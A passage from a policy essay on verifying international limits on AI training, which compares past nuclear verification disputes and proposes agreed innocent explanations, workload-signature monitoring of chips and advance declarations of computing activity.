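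The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and blamed scarce information and poor analysis. The analysts, at least, made an honest mistake. Administration officials are harder to judge. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that they played down dissent from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. This made the evidence sound stronger than it was, but it doesn't show that they disbelieved the charge.

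### The 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments there around the same time, which made the tremor look more suspicious. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts told senior officials the tremor came from a nuclear explosion. American diplomats asked Russia whether it had broken its pledge not to test.

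The Washington Times reported the suspicion on August 28. That day Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said the tremor was "an ordinary earthquake" under the Kara Sea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). The Russian government said its work at the site consisted of subcritical tests, which do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States was conducting similar tests in Nevada.

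Seismologists could check this without Russia's help. A tremor sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, so the delay between their arrivals grows with distance. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometers per second,

distance ≈ delay in seconds × (8 × 4.6) ÷ (8 − 4.6) ≈ 11 kilometers for each second of delay.

If a tremor is 100 kilometers farther from a station, the delay is about nine seconds longer. Seismologists can combine the distances from several stations to work out where the waves started. Ringdal, at the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR, "very quickly" placed the event in the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometers from the test site (Ringdal 1997).

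It was harder to tell an earthquake from an explosion. An explosion pushes rock outward and produces relatively strong pressure waves, while a slipping fault produces relatively strong shear waves. For a small event, comparing the two kinds of waves requires high-frequency recordings from nearby. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in *Nature*, notes that a key Norwegian station, ARCESS, had no data for the event. Seismologists who analyzed other recordings still concluded that it was an earthquake. A tiny aftershock at the same place several hours later supported their conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*.

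The American government took longer to accept this than outside experts. On November 4, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found it was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. *Testing the CTB Regime* criticizes this as an evasion that made the international monitoring system look weaker than it was.

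Russia demanded an apology, and the episode gave opponents of the test-ban treaty an argument that nobody could verify compliance. The Washington Post's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reported that, according to some officials and scientists, the CIA and senior policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake. That reluctance might explain why they took so long to withdraw the charge, but it does not mean they knew the charge was false when they made it.

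### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials became suspicious of a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometers northwest of North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the amount of soil removed led some to think the tunnels could hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Nearby dams and a pipeline might supply cooling water. Such a facility would have violated the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its nuclear weapons program.

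North Korean officials first said the tunnels were for storing food, and later that they had to do with national security. The first explanation could have been true. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued from his many visits to the country that it used underground facilities for many purposes. He also believed that intelligence officials had leaked the suspicion about the tunnels to influence American policy. He recommended an inspection before drawing conclusions.

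North Korea initially wanted $300 million for access. In March 1999, after four rounds of talks, it agreed to a visit. A team of 14 Americans examined the site from May 20 to 22, about five months after the two governments discussed it in December. The team found a large complex of empty tunnels, but State Department spokesman James Rubin said that construction had not yet reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would be there, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The empty tunnels showed that no reactor was running, but not what North Korea planned to put there. A second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000, which made a secret reactor project less likely.

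The Americans never needed to accept North Korea's explanation of what the tunnels were for. When a reporter asked Rubin what that explanation was, he replied that the United States was interested in "the facts on the ground".

North Korea gained from the dispute. It dropped its demand for cash, and the United States gave it a pilot project for growing potatoes and continued to send large amounts of food. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, from the World Food Program and other organizations after the inspection. The Arms Control Association reported that the American government insisted its food aid was purely humanitarian, but the total value matched what North Korea had first asked for. Other governments might conclude that they can benefit from looking suspicious, though there is no sign that North Korea dug the tunnels for that reason.

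### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against missiles. It allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide a missile defense. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar 30 stories high near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, with its antenna facing inland.

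The United States called this a violation. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. That explanation was false, and some of them knew it. In an internal note of December 24, 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because it faced a direction the treaty did not allow in order to cover a possible path of attack from the northeast. He also mentioned the "numerous explanations" about space that his government had given the Americans.

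The Reagan administration stood to gain from the charge because it wanted to build its own missile defenses. But prominent supporters of arms control, including Paul Warnke and Robert McNamara, also said that the radar broke the treaty (Arms Control Wonk 2019). Because they wanted to preserve the treaty, their agreement gave outsiders good reason to take the charge seriously.

The radar's location and orientation were known without an inspection. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that the location was a violation whether or not there were any electronics inside. The Soviet government nevertheless tried to keep the station or get something in return for giving it up. It offered to turn the radar into an international space center, and it also offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years.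 At times it demanded that the Americans dismantle their own radars in Greenland and England. The United States refused and declared in 1988 that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state that the radar was for early warning, and that the Soviet Union had built it at Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper and more convenient to build there. A legal site would have been in the far northeast of Siberia, where the climate is much harsher. Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly on October 23, nearly three years after Katayev's note. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers had started dismantling the station by May 1990.

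The Soviet Union lost the radar and had delayed a strategic weapons treaty that it wanted. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* adds that the violation had strengthened Reagan's case for missile defense. If Shevardnadze's account is right, however, the Soviet Union had broken the treaty to save money on a warning station, and the worst interpretation, that it was using the radar to run a nationwide missile defense, was wrong.

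### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A current dispute depends on a much weaker signal than the one in 1997. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China on February 6, 2026, of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometers away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

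The station belongs to a worldwide monitoring network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). In its first reply, CTBTO (2026) said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. After Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak to determine their cause. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometers apart, which does not look like a single explosion, but such faint events are difficult to locate precisely.

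NORSAR found the strong pressure waves expected from an explosion, but cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," its head of verification, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Satellite images were also inconclusive.

DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimates that in rock this makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Decoupling is a real method that both the United States and the Soviet Union tried. But the claim that China used it makes the charge hard to disprove,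 because a strong signal would have suggested a test and DiNanno can explain a weak one as a muffled test.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's stored data for signals that resembled those of past events in the region. He found 30 events in three days, nearly all missing from the official bulletin. Twenty happened during the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Human analysts have not confirmed these results, and most of the events came from areas with a history of such activity. Still, if the region has about ten small events a day, one on June 22 is not remarkable.

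China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The United States therefore had a possible motive, but nobody has shown that its officials doubt the charge. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement in China's defense, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026). That statement does not rule out a Chinese test, since the network might miss a test of less than 500 tonnes.

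The test-ban treaty has ways to investigate such claims, but members cannot use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including by the United States and China. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of decoupled blasts, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. The data may help detect future tests but may not be enough to explain one faint signal from 2020.

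### What settled the disputes

| Dispute | Was the suspicion right? | What settled it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's tubes | No | A search after the invasion | More than two years from the first theory |
| 1997 tremor | No | Seismic data from several countries | 80 days for the CIA, much less for outside experts |
| Kumchang-ri | No nuclear facility found | Two visits | Five months from the first talks to the first visit |
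| Krasnoyarsk | Yes | Soviet admission | Nearly three years from Katayev's note |
| Alleged Chinese test | Unknown | Nothing so far | Open since February 2026 |

Good technical evidence was available early in the disputes over the tubes, the tremor and the radar. The American government still believed that Iraq was building centrifuges, and the Soviet government still did not tell the truth about the radar. The evidence slowly prevailed in the 1997 dispute over the tremor, perhaps partly because foreign and university seismologists had their own recordings and could contradict the CIA in public. The best experts on the tubes, by contrast, worked for the American government, and the agencies that disagreed with them could shut them out. The stakes were also lower for the tremor, since nobody was preparing a war over it. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered more.

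The visit to Kumchang-ri shows that a suspicious government can accept an answer it did not expect. The United States had negotiated in advance what its team could do, and the North Koreans let the team do all of it, so American officials would have found it hard to call the visit inadequate.

An accused state's behavior is a poor guide to whether it is guilty. North Korea changed its story and asked for money, but the inspectors found no nuclear facility. Soviet officials told much the same story about space for years, and it was false. A company that keeps changing its explanation of what its data center does may be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting a military customer.

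None of these cases includes proof that an accusation was a pretext. They are better evidence of what can happen when accusers believe what they say. Even then, Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons program, and its explanation counted against it. An accuser that didn't care about the truth could have treated Iraq the same way, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the difference.

### What would be left to inspect in a data center

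A state accused of a forbidden training run would have less physical evidence to show inspectors than North Korea did. Inspectors could learn something at Kumchang-ri after five months because tunnels stay in place and a reactor is hard to remove. Chips look the same whatever they have computed, and the trained model is a file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so someone could carry it out of the building on a single drive. The operator also controls the logs and may delete or rewrite them.

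Seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record an event near Russia and publish what it found. Computing has no comparable network of foreign sensors. Workload signatures can usually be measured only at or near the site, so a neutral country could not use its own records to clear the accused.

Kitov could reexamine the June 2020 events with better methods years later because the stations had stored their data. A better way to detect AI training would be just as useful in an old dispute, but only if someone trustworthy had recorded the site's power use or computations at the time.

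The Soviet explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar was open to challenge because anyone could compare it with the radar's position and direction, but a false claim that a data center only serves customers cannot be checked this way.

The mistake over Iraq's tubes would be especially easy to repeat with AI, because an analyst who asks whether a large data center could have trained a forbidden model will nearly always find that it could. Iraq's best defense was a declaration about its rockets that it had made in 1996, five years before anyone proposed the centrifuge theory. A data center operator would have similar evidence if it had described its regular batch jobs before coming under suspicion. But Iraq's declaration did not help, because the analysts were not obliged to give it any weight.

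## Agreeing on innocent explanations in advance

The parties to an AI agreement could require each other to consider evidence like Iraq's declaration. They would list accepted explanations, which are innocent causes of suspicious signs, and the evidence that confirms each one. If an accused state produced that evidence, the other parties would have to treat the sign as explained. If it produced none in time, they could investigate further.

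### A tolerance for small breaches

American and Soviet negotiators tried something similar in 1974. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but even a bomb's designers could not predict its yield exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons might exceed the limit by accident. The two sides therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Ifft, who had been deputy to the chief American negotiator.

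The terms appear in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, which contains instructions from President Ford's national security adviser. Either side could ask for consultations about a breach, and the United States would review each breach to check that it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit. Scowcroft told the American ambassador not to commit himself on how large a "slight" breach could be.

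The head of the US arms control agency thought this "too loose" and wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet promise to follow them (Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*). His concern was reasonable, because if one side tested at 180 kilotons, it could call the excess slight, the other could call it serious, and the wording would support both. But if the parties had agreed to tolerate a specific figure, such as 170 kilotons, weapons designers might have started to treat that figure as the limit.

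Accusations of Soviet cheating soon leaked to newspaper columnists anyway. The tolerance for slight breaches did not help, because the same seismic data could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. The Soviet test site had harder rock than the American one, and British seismologists, who corrected for this better, estimated lower yields. Ifft reports that others took years to accept that the British were right.

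The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have made the estimates more accurate, but only after ratification, which took until 1990. By then the two countries had found a better method. In 1988 each measured one of the other's explosions with a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by starting to collect the confirming evidence on the day they sign, without waiting for ratification.

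The same negotiators dealt more successfully with peaceful nuclear explosions, which both countries had used in engineering experiments. Because they could not reliably tell from an explosion what it was for, they agreed to classify explosions by location, so that nobody had to prove intent. Any explosion inside a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty with its own inspections.

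### What goes into an entry

An entry in an AI agreement would need five parts. The definition should rely on things inspectors can observe, as the rule about test sites did. For example, inspectors can check for "unpowered chips in a declared warehouse, with a named foreign buyer", but "chips that the owner plans to sell abroad" is a poor definition because it depends on the owner's intentions. The entry also has to name the sign it explains, so that a state cannot use a grid emergency to explain a surge in chip imports.

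The parties should name the confirming evidence before any dispute, when neither side knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. A deadline for producing that evidence, counted from the day another party asks for it, stops a violator from stalling and shortens the time an innocent state spends under suspicion, but it should leave an honest operator enough time to find its records. A limit on the size or duration of the claimed activity restricts how much forbidden work a violator could hide behind one claim.

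The five entries below are an illustration and do not come from any treaty or published proposal.

| Explanation | Sign it explains | Confirming evidence | Deadline | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch inference: a finished model processes a stored set of inputs | Regular power rhythm at full load, little customer traffic | Job log, samples of inputs and outputs, current readings at some chips | 7 days | 5 million chip-hours per job |
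| Scientific simulation: a program models a physical system without training an AI model | High, regular load for days or weeks | Program, input files and results, current readings at some chips | 14 days | 30 days on up to 5,000 chips |
| Equipment testing: engineers run training steps on new or repaired chips and discard every update | Full load with a training signature | Installation or repair records, logs of the discarded updates | 3 days | 24 hours per installation or repair |
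| Power swing requested by the grid: a site changes its load on the grid operator's instruction | Sudden fall in power, then recovery | Dated instruction from the grid operator | 2 days | Size and times in the instruction |
| Chips held for re-export: unpowered chips in a declared warehouse, with a named foreign buyer | Imports beyond what declared data centers can hold | Serial numbers, a visit to the warehouse, the buyer's receipt after shipping | 10 days | 10,000 chips for 90 days |

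The grid entry is probably the easiest to confirm because the evidence comes from another organization. In some countries, though, the state controls both the grid and the data center. For chips held for re-export, inspectors should switch on a random sample, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled auditors with servers that did not work.

Equipment testing is the weakest entry, because the only evidence that engineers discarded the updates is in logs the operator controls, so the parties would have to rely mainly on the limit. In the 100-megawatt building with 70,000 chips, 24 hours of testing is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.4 percent of a threshold of 10^26. A violator could gain something from one false claim, but would need about 40 to complete a run that reaches the threshold.

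### Recording what permitted work looks like

Negotiators could also describe innocent work by its measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors record the workload signature of each permitted activity at the site itself:

1. The operator runs a permitted workload, such as inference with a particular model, while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running.
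2. The inspector records the chips' power draw, network traffic or other outside measurements.
3. The inspector leaves the code alone from then on and checks only whether new measurements match an approved signature.
4. If they stop matching, the inspector may look at the code again, either to find a violation or to add a new kind of permitted work.

Approved signatures should be harder to fool than a general detector of AI training built from recordings made elsewhere. A violator has to make training look like the specific work it declared, whereas with a general detector it can try to imitate anything the detector accepts. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, for example, caught only 48 to 88 percent of training that an operator had diluted with other work, though adding a second test that looks for parameter updates raised this to at least 98 percent.

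Inspectors who read an operator's code could learn valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live at the site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. They also expect a model that answers questions about sports to leave much the same signature as one that answers questions about cybersecurity. If so, the operator could make the recordings with harmless questions and keep the sensitive ones private. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier record permitted work on its own hardware. This requires less access, but the signatures might not match those from the operator's chips.

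It is also unclear how narrowly to define a workload. The same model might need separate signatures for running on 16 chips and on 128. Very narrow definitions would require inspectors to return after every software change, while broad ones would leave more room for training that resembles permitted work.

### The November 2026 experiment

Kimpson tested the idea on a single H200 chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of its current draw while it trained a small model, ran inference, did non-AI work or sat idle. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

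He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described the shape of the current in each with 25 numbers. An isolation forest then learned what the declared work looked like. This method splits the data at random, again and again, and gives a high score to any window that it can separate from the rest in a few splits. To decide which scores were suspicious, Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work:

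threshold = the score that 95 percent of these windows do not exceed.

The monitor scored a new window every second, each overlapping the previous one, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows with training, though it was built without any examples of training. This included training that Kimpson disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. He also hid 188 short episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

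These results depended on complete recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. An inspector who forgot to record idle chips could therefore make an innocent operator look like a constant violator, and a hostile government could publish the alarms without mentioning the mistake. The mistake would at least be easy to notice, since everyone would know the chips were idle.

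A different mistake was harder to notice. When idling was missing from the examples but present in the recordings used to set the threshold, its high scores pushed the threshold up. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, but it seemed to work perfectly because it raised no false alarms. Inspectors could detect this mistake by deliberately running some training, since the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of it.

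An operator could also cheat during the recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds, to the half-hour of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of disguised training but still flagged nearly all ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with disguised training as well.

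They would also have to record signatures on several days. In a rough check, signatures from about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm in this system means only that a chip did something its operator had not declared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but do not treat as proof of a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its plans. With a list of accepted explanations, both sides would know which reasons count and how to confirm them.

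### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable. But if a verifier watched 100,000 chips separately and each produced false alarms at that rate, the total would be

100,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 270,000 alarms a day.

No inspectorate could investigate that many, but the figure is very rough because it comes from one event. If false alarms are rare and independent, observing one is consistent with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 in the same period. The daily total could then be between 7,000 and 1.5 million.

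Even this range may be too narrow for a busy data center. The alarm occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. Only 28 minutes were spent generating text, with no alarms. By Kimpson's calculation, the true rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or 15 million a day for 100,000 chips. He did not test other chips, larger models or changing customer traffic, which might raise or lower the rate.

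The verifier could reduce the number of investigations by looking at many chips together. Kimpson's idle chip spent at most about 0.1 percent of its time in alarm. If the same were true of 100,000 chips and their false alarms were independent, about 100 would be in alarm at any moment. A training run on 10,000 chips would stand out. The parties might agree to investigate only when more than 1,000 chips were in alarm at once. A violator could stay below that number, but with 1,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, it would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A violator could go faster by using several data centers, so the verifier would also have to compare sites.

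False alarms will not always be independent. New serving software might change the current on all 100,000 chips in a building and set off their alarms within minutes, but the operator would then have only one event to explain.

### What a violator could learn from the list

The main objection to accepted explanations is that a violator could read them and learn which story to tell, what evidence to prepare and how long it could continue before the time limit ran out. Kimpson and colleagues raise a technical version of this problem. A verifier could keep a list of harmless power rhythms at each facility and ignore them, but an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one. For example, to match the rhythm that power management caused on the chip the researchers measured, each training step would have to take between 2.2 and 3.2 seconds.

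Keeping the list secret would not help much. Violators can think of excuses such as batch inference without reading a treaty, while an innocent operator would not know which records to keep. The accuser could also change what counts as an explanation after hearing the answer. A published list does give a violator more certainty about what will satisfy inspectors, so the explanations on it need to be hard to fake.

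The best protection is to write each entry so that inspectors can disprove the explanation if it is false. The parties could accept power management as an explanation only for small swings, because its rhythm partly cancels out across many chips and the rhythm of training does not. Batteries that smooth a site's power use are another example, since they can also hide training from an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a second meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect the training. A meter on the batteries would too, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

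Random spot checks work even when a false claim looks convincing on paper. Under the illustrative limit of 5 million chip-hours, one batch job can hide about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a violator would need 14 false claims to reach 10^26. If inspectors thoroughly checked one claim in ten, chosen at random, and always recognized a false one, their chance of catching the violator would be

1 − 0.9^14 ≈ 77 percent.

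An honest operator with 14 such jobs would typically face one or two checks. Spreading the work over several sites would not help the violator, because it would still need to make at least 14 claims. If something looked wrong, inspectors could check more often for a while, as Baker and colleagues recommend for ambiguous findings. Checking one claim in five would raise the chance of catching the violator to 96 percent. But a check can only be as reliable as the evidence behind the entry, so checks would add little for equipment tests.

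Periodic revision is a slower remedy. The parties will need it because companies keep inventing new kinds of work, and each entry could expire after a year unless the parties renew it. But a violator that discovered a weak entry just after a revision could exploit it until the next one. In a year, the 70,000-chip building could perform almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Revision also lets a hostile state block an entry for its rival's new but harmless work, then accuse the rival of doing something not on the list.

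For that reason, the list needs a category for explanations that nobody foresaw. The nuclear test-ban treaty also uses an open-ended list. An annex, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), lists measured properties that analysts use to screen suspicious events, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 2 to the Protocol* notes that this list is not exhaustive.

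A residual class is also the easiest part of the list to abuse, since a violator can fit almost any story into it. The parties could require more evidence than for a listed explanation, inspect every claim instead of a sample, and allow each site only one or two such claims a year. A company that repeatedly used the class for the same kind of work would have to propose a new entry, with its own evidence requirements and limit.

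## Declaring AI activity in advance

An accepted explanation helps only after someone has become suspicious. States could prevent many suspicions by telling each other beforehand what their chips will be doing. They can do this with a declaration, which is a state's formal statement of its chips, data centers or planned computing activity. Once a state has declared a heavy computing load, the other parties expect it and need to ask about it only if what they observe differs from the declaration.

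Suppose state B declares that its 100-megawatt data center will serve customers all year at 60 to 90 megawatts, except for a batch job at full load from June 3 to June 16. If state A's analysts see two weeks of full load in June, they can check it against the declaration and move on, but the same load in September would give them reason to ask B for an explanation.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Say that one site in 100 is secretly training, that every such site runs at full load for two weeks each quarter, and that half of the innocent sites do too. Seeing a full load then raises the chance that a site is training from 1 percent to only 2 percent. Now suppose that innocent operators declare nine out of ten of these loads and violators declare none. Only 5 percent of innocent sites would have an undeclared full load, so the chance that a site with one is training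 is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 percent.

That justifies a question but hardly an accusation. The calculation also assumes that violators declare nothing, but they could declare a batch job that does not exist.

An AI agreement could require the parties to treat a load as explained when it matches a declaration, unless they have separate evidence that the declaration is false.

### What to declare, and to whom

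Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns chips and declaring what the chips do. They consider ownership less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The declarations of use they envisage would include models, training data and code, a developer's most valuable secrets. They therefore propose making and checking these declarations with technology that keeps the contents confidential.

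*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed terms for AI. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require parties to report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start. The first three rows of the table below come from that draft, and the last is an illustration.

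| What the state declares | When | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and their locations | Within 120 days of the treaty's start, then at least every 90 days | Type, number, serial numbers where available, connections between chips |
| Chip transfers | 14 days before | Route, custody and receipt, for international transfers |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Before the run starts | All training code and data, estimated total FLOP |
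| Unusual loads | 2 days before | Site, expected power, start, end and reason |

The chip register would cover any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. This would settle whether broken chips count toward a limit, one of the mundane disagreements a limit on chips could cause. In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable.

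Under this draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a run in writing, even if it had been reported, so either country could block the other's training. Daley considers a milder rule for the two countries, under which a run of any size is legal if the state declares it in advance and allows monitoring. This would give each side warning of the other's progress. But he notes that a state has no reason to give its rival that warning if it expects a lasting advantage from being first.

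States also have to decide who receives the declarations. Scher and colleagues would send them to a joint technical body, which would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Limiting who sees the declarations protects secrets, but it also makes pretextual accusations easier. If only A had received B's declaration, A could accuse B without mentioning it, and other countries would not know that B had announced the load. The technical body could prevent this by confirming that B had filed a matching declaration before the load began, without publishing the contents.

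### Notice of launches, explosions and exercises

States already give each other advance notice of several activities that others could mistake for something worse.

| Agreement | Activity | Notice | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement (1988) | Any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area |
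| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before the launch | Class of missile or rocket, time window, launch area, direction |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | A single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more | In advance if possible; voluntary | Place, time, amount and type of explosive, layout, purpose |
| Vienna Document (2011) | Exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds | At least 42 days | Purpose, dates, area, forces taking part |

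The 1988 agreement requires very little information. Under the text in FAS's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1988), a notice is valid for four days from the planned date, and a state that cancels the launch does not have to report the cancellation. For a submarine launch, the state needs to name only a quarter of an ocean, or a sea or bay. It can also choose the size of the impact area. The notice lets the receiving state recognize the launch as a test but does not describe what is being tested.

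These modest terms were easy to agree on. According to a White House summary from the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the idea and offered a very similar draft on a Sunday. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later.

The two countries still use it 38 years later. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that modest, clearly defined launch agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed. For instance, a plan for a joint American-Russian center to exchange launch data collapsed over missile defense and a lack of trust.

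An AI agreement would lack two advantages of the missile launch agreement. A country that test-launches a missile wants its rival to know that it is only a test, because mistaking it for an attack could lead to nuclear war. Both countries also have satellites that can detect a launch within minutes, so neither could expect to skip a notice without being caught. A developer that doesn't give notice of a training run risks much less, and its rival may never find out.

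Under the Hague Code, a politically binding arrangement, states file an annual declaration on their missile policies. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that only about a third of members filed one in 2005, but more than two thirds did a few years later. The improvement came mostly from states without missiles, after the members introduced a short form for states with nothing to report. The paper calls the filing record of states that have missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory". That record is little evidence that the declarations are true, however, because the Code has no way to verify them, as the Swedish research institute SIPRI notes.

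Members have also used notices to bargain. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported in 2010 that the United States would start announcing most of its launches, partly to encourage Russia to do the same.

China has not joined the Code. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, but Alberque and colleagues report that it has refused a formal agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. It did notify the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. China may therefore be more willing to announce a particular AI training run than to accept a standing duty to announce all of them.

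The test-ban treaty is not in force, and its notices would be voluntary anyway, so there is little compliance to judge. But its protocol contains a useful idea for frequent activities. States can describe the mines and quarries that regularly set off large blasts, including what the blasts are for and how often they happen. A data center that runs a large batch job every weekend could likewise declare the pattern once instead of filing 52 notices a year.

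Disputes can arise when a notice brings further obligations. Under the Vienna Document, which covers Europe and parts of Central Asia, states must invite foreign observers if an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. Before the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus put the number at about 12,700, while Germany's defense minister said more than 100,000 were taking part. Both sides could claim their count was right because Russia treated other exercises held around the same time as separate. Exercises that begin without warning to the troops themselves are exempt from the 42 days' notice, and Russia has used this exemption for very large ones.

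Developers could split a training run in the same way. An operator might run four jobs at 90 percent of the threshold, each starting from the model the previous one produced, and say that none required a notice. The agreement's threshold would have to apply to the total training that goes into a model. The Vienna Document also has a procedure for asking about unusual military activity, which matters most when a state has given no notice.

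### What companies already have to report

The European Union's AI Act contains the main current duty to report large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Because a company has to reserve chips for such a run, it will normally know beforehand that it will reach the threshold.

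But a company that claimed the run had grown unexpectedly could notify the Commission after passing the threshold. The 70,000-chip building in the earlier examples can perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days, so it could perform another 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the two weeks allowed for the notice.

The former American reporting rule, which had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered both planned and ongoing training, and also required companies to report large computing clusters. Both sets of rules cover what companies report to their own regulators. A government could use these reports to prepare its treaty declarations, but it would need legal authority to share company secrets, and a rival would still have to trust it to share everything.

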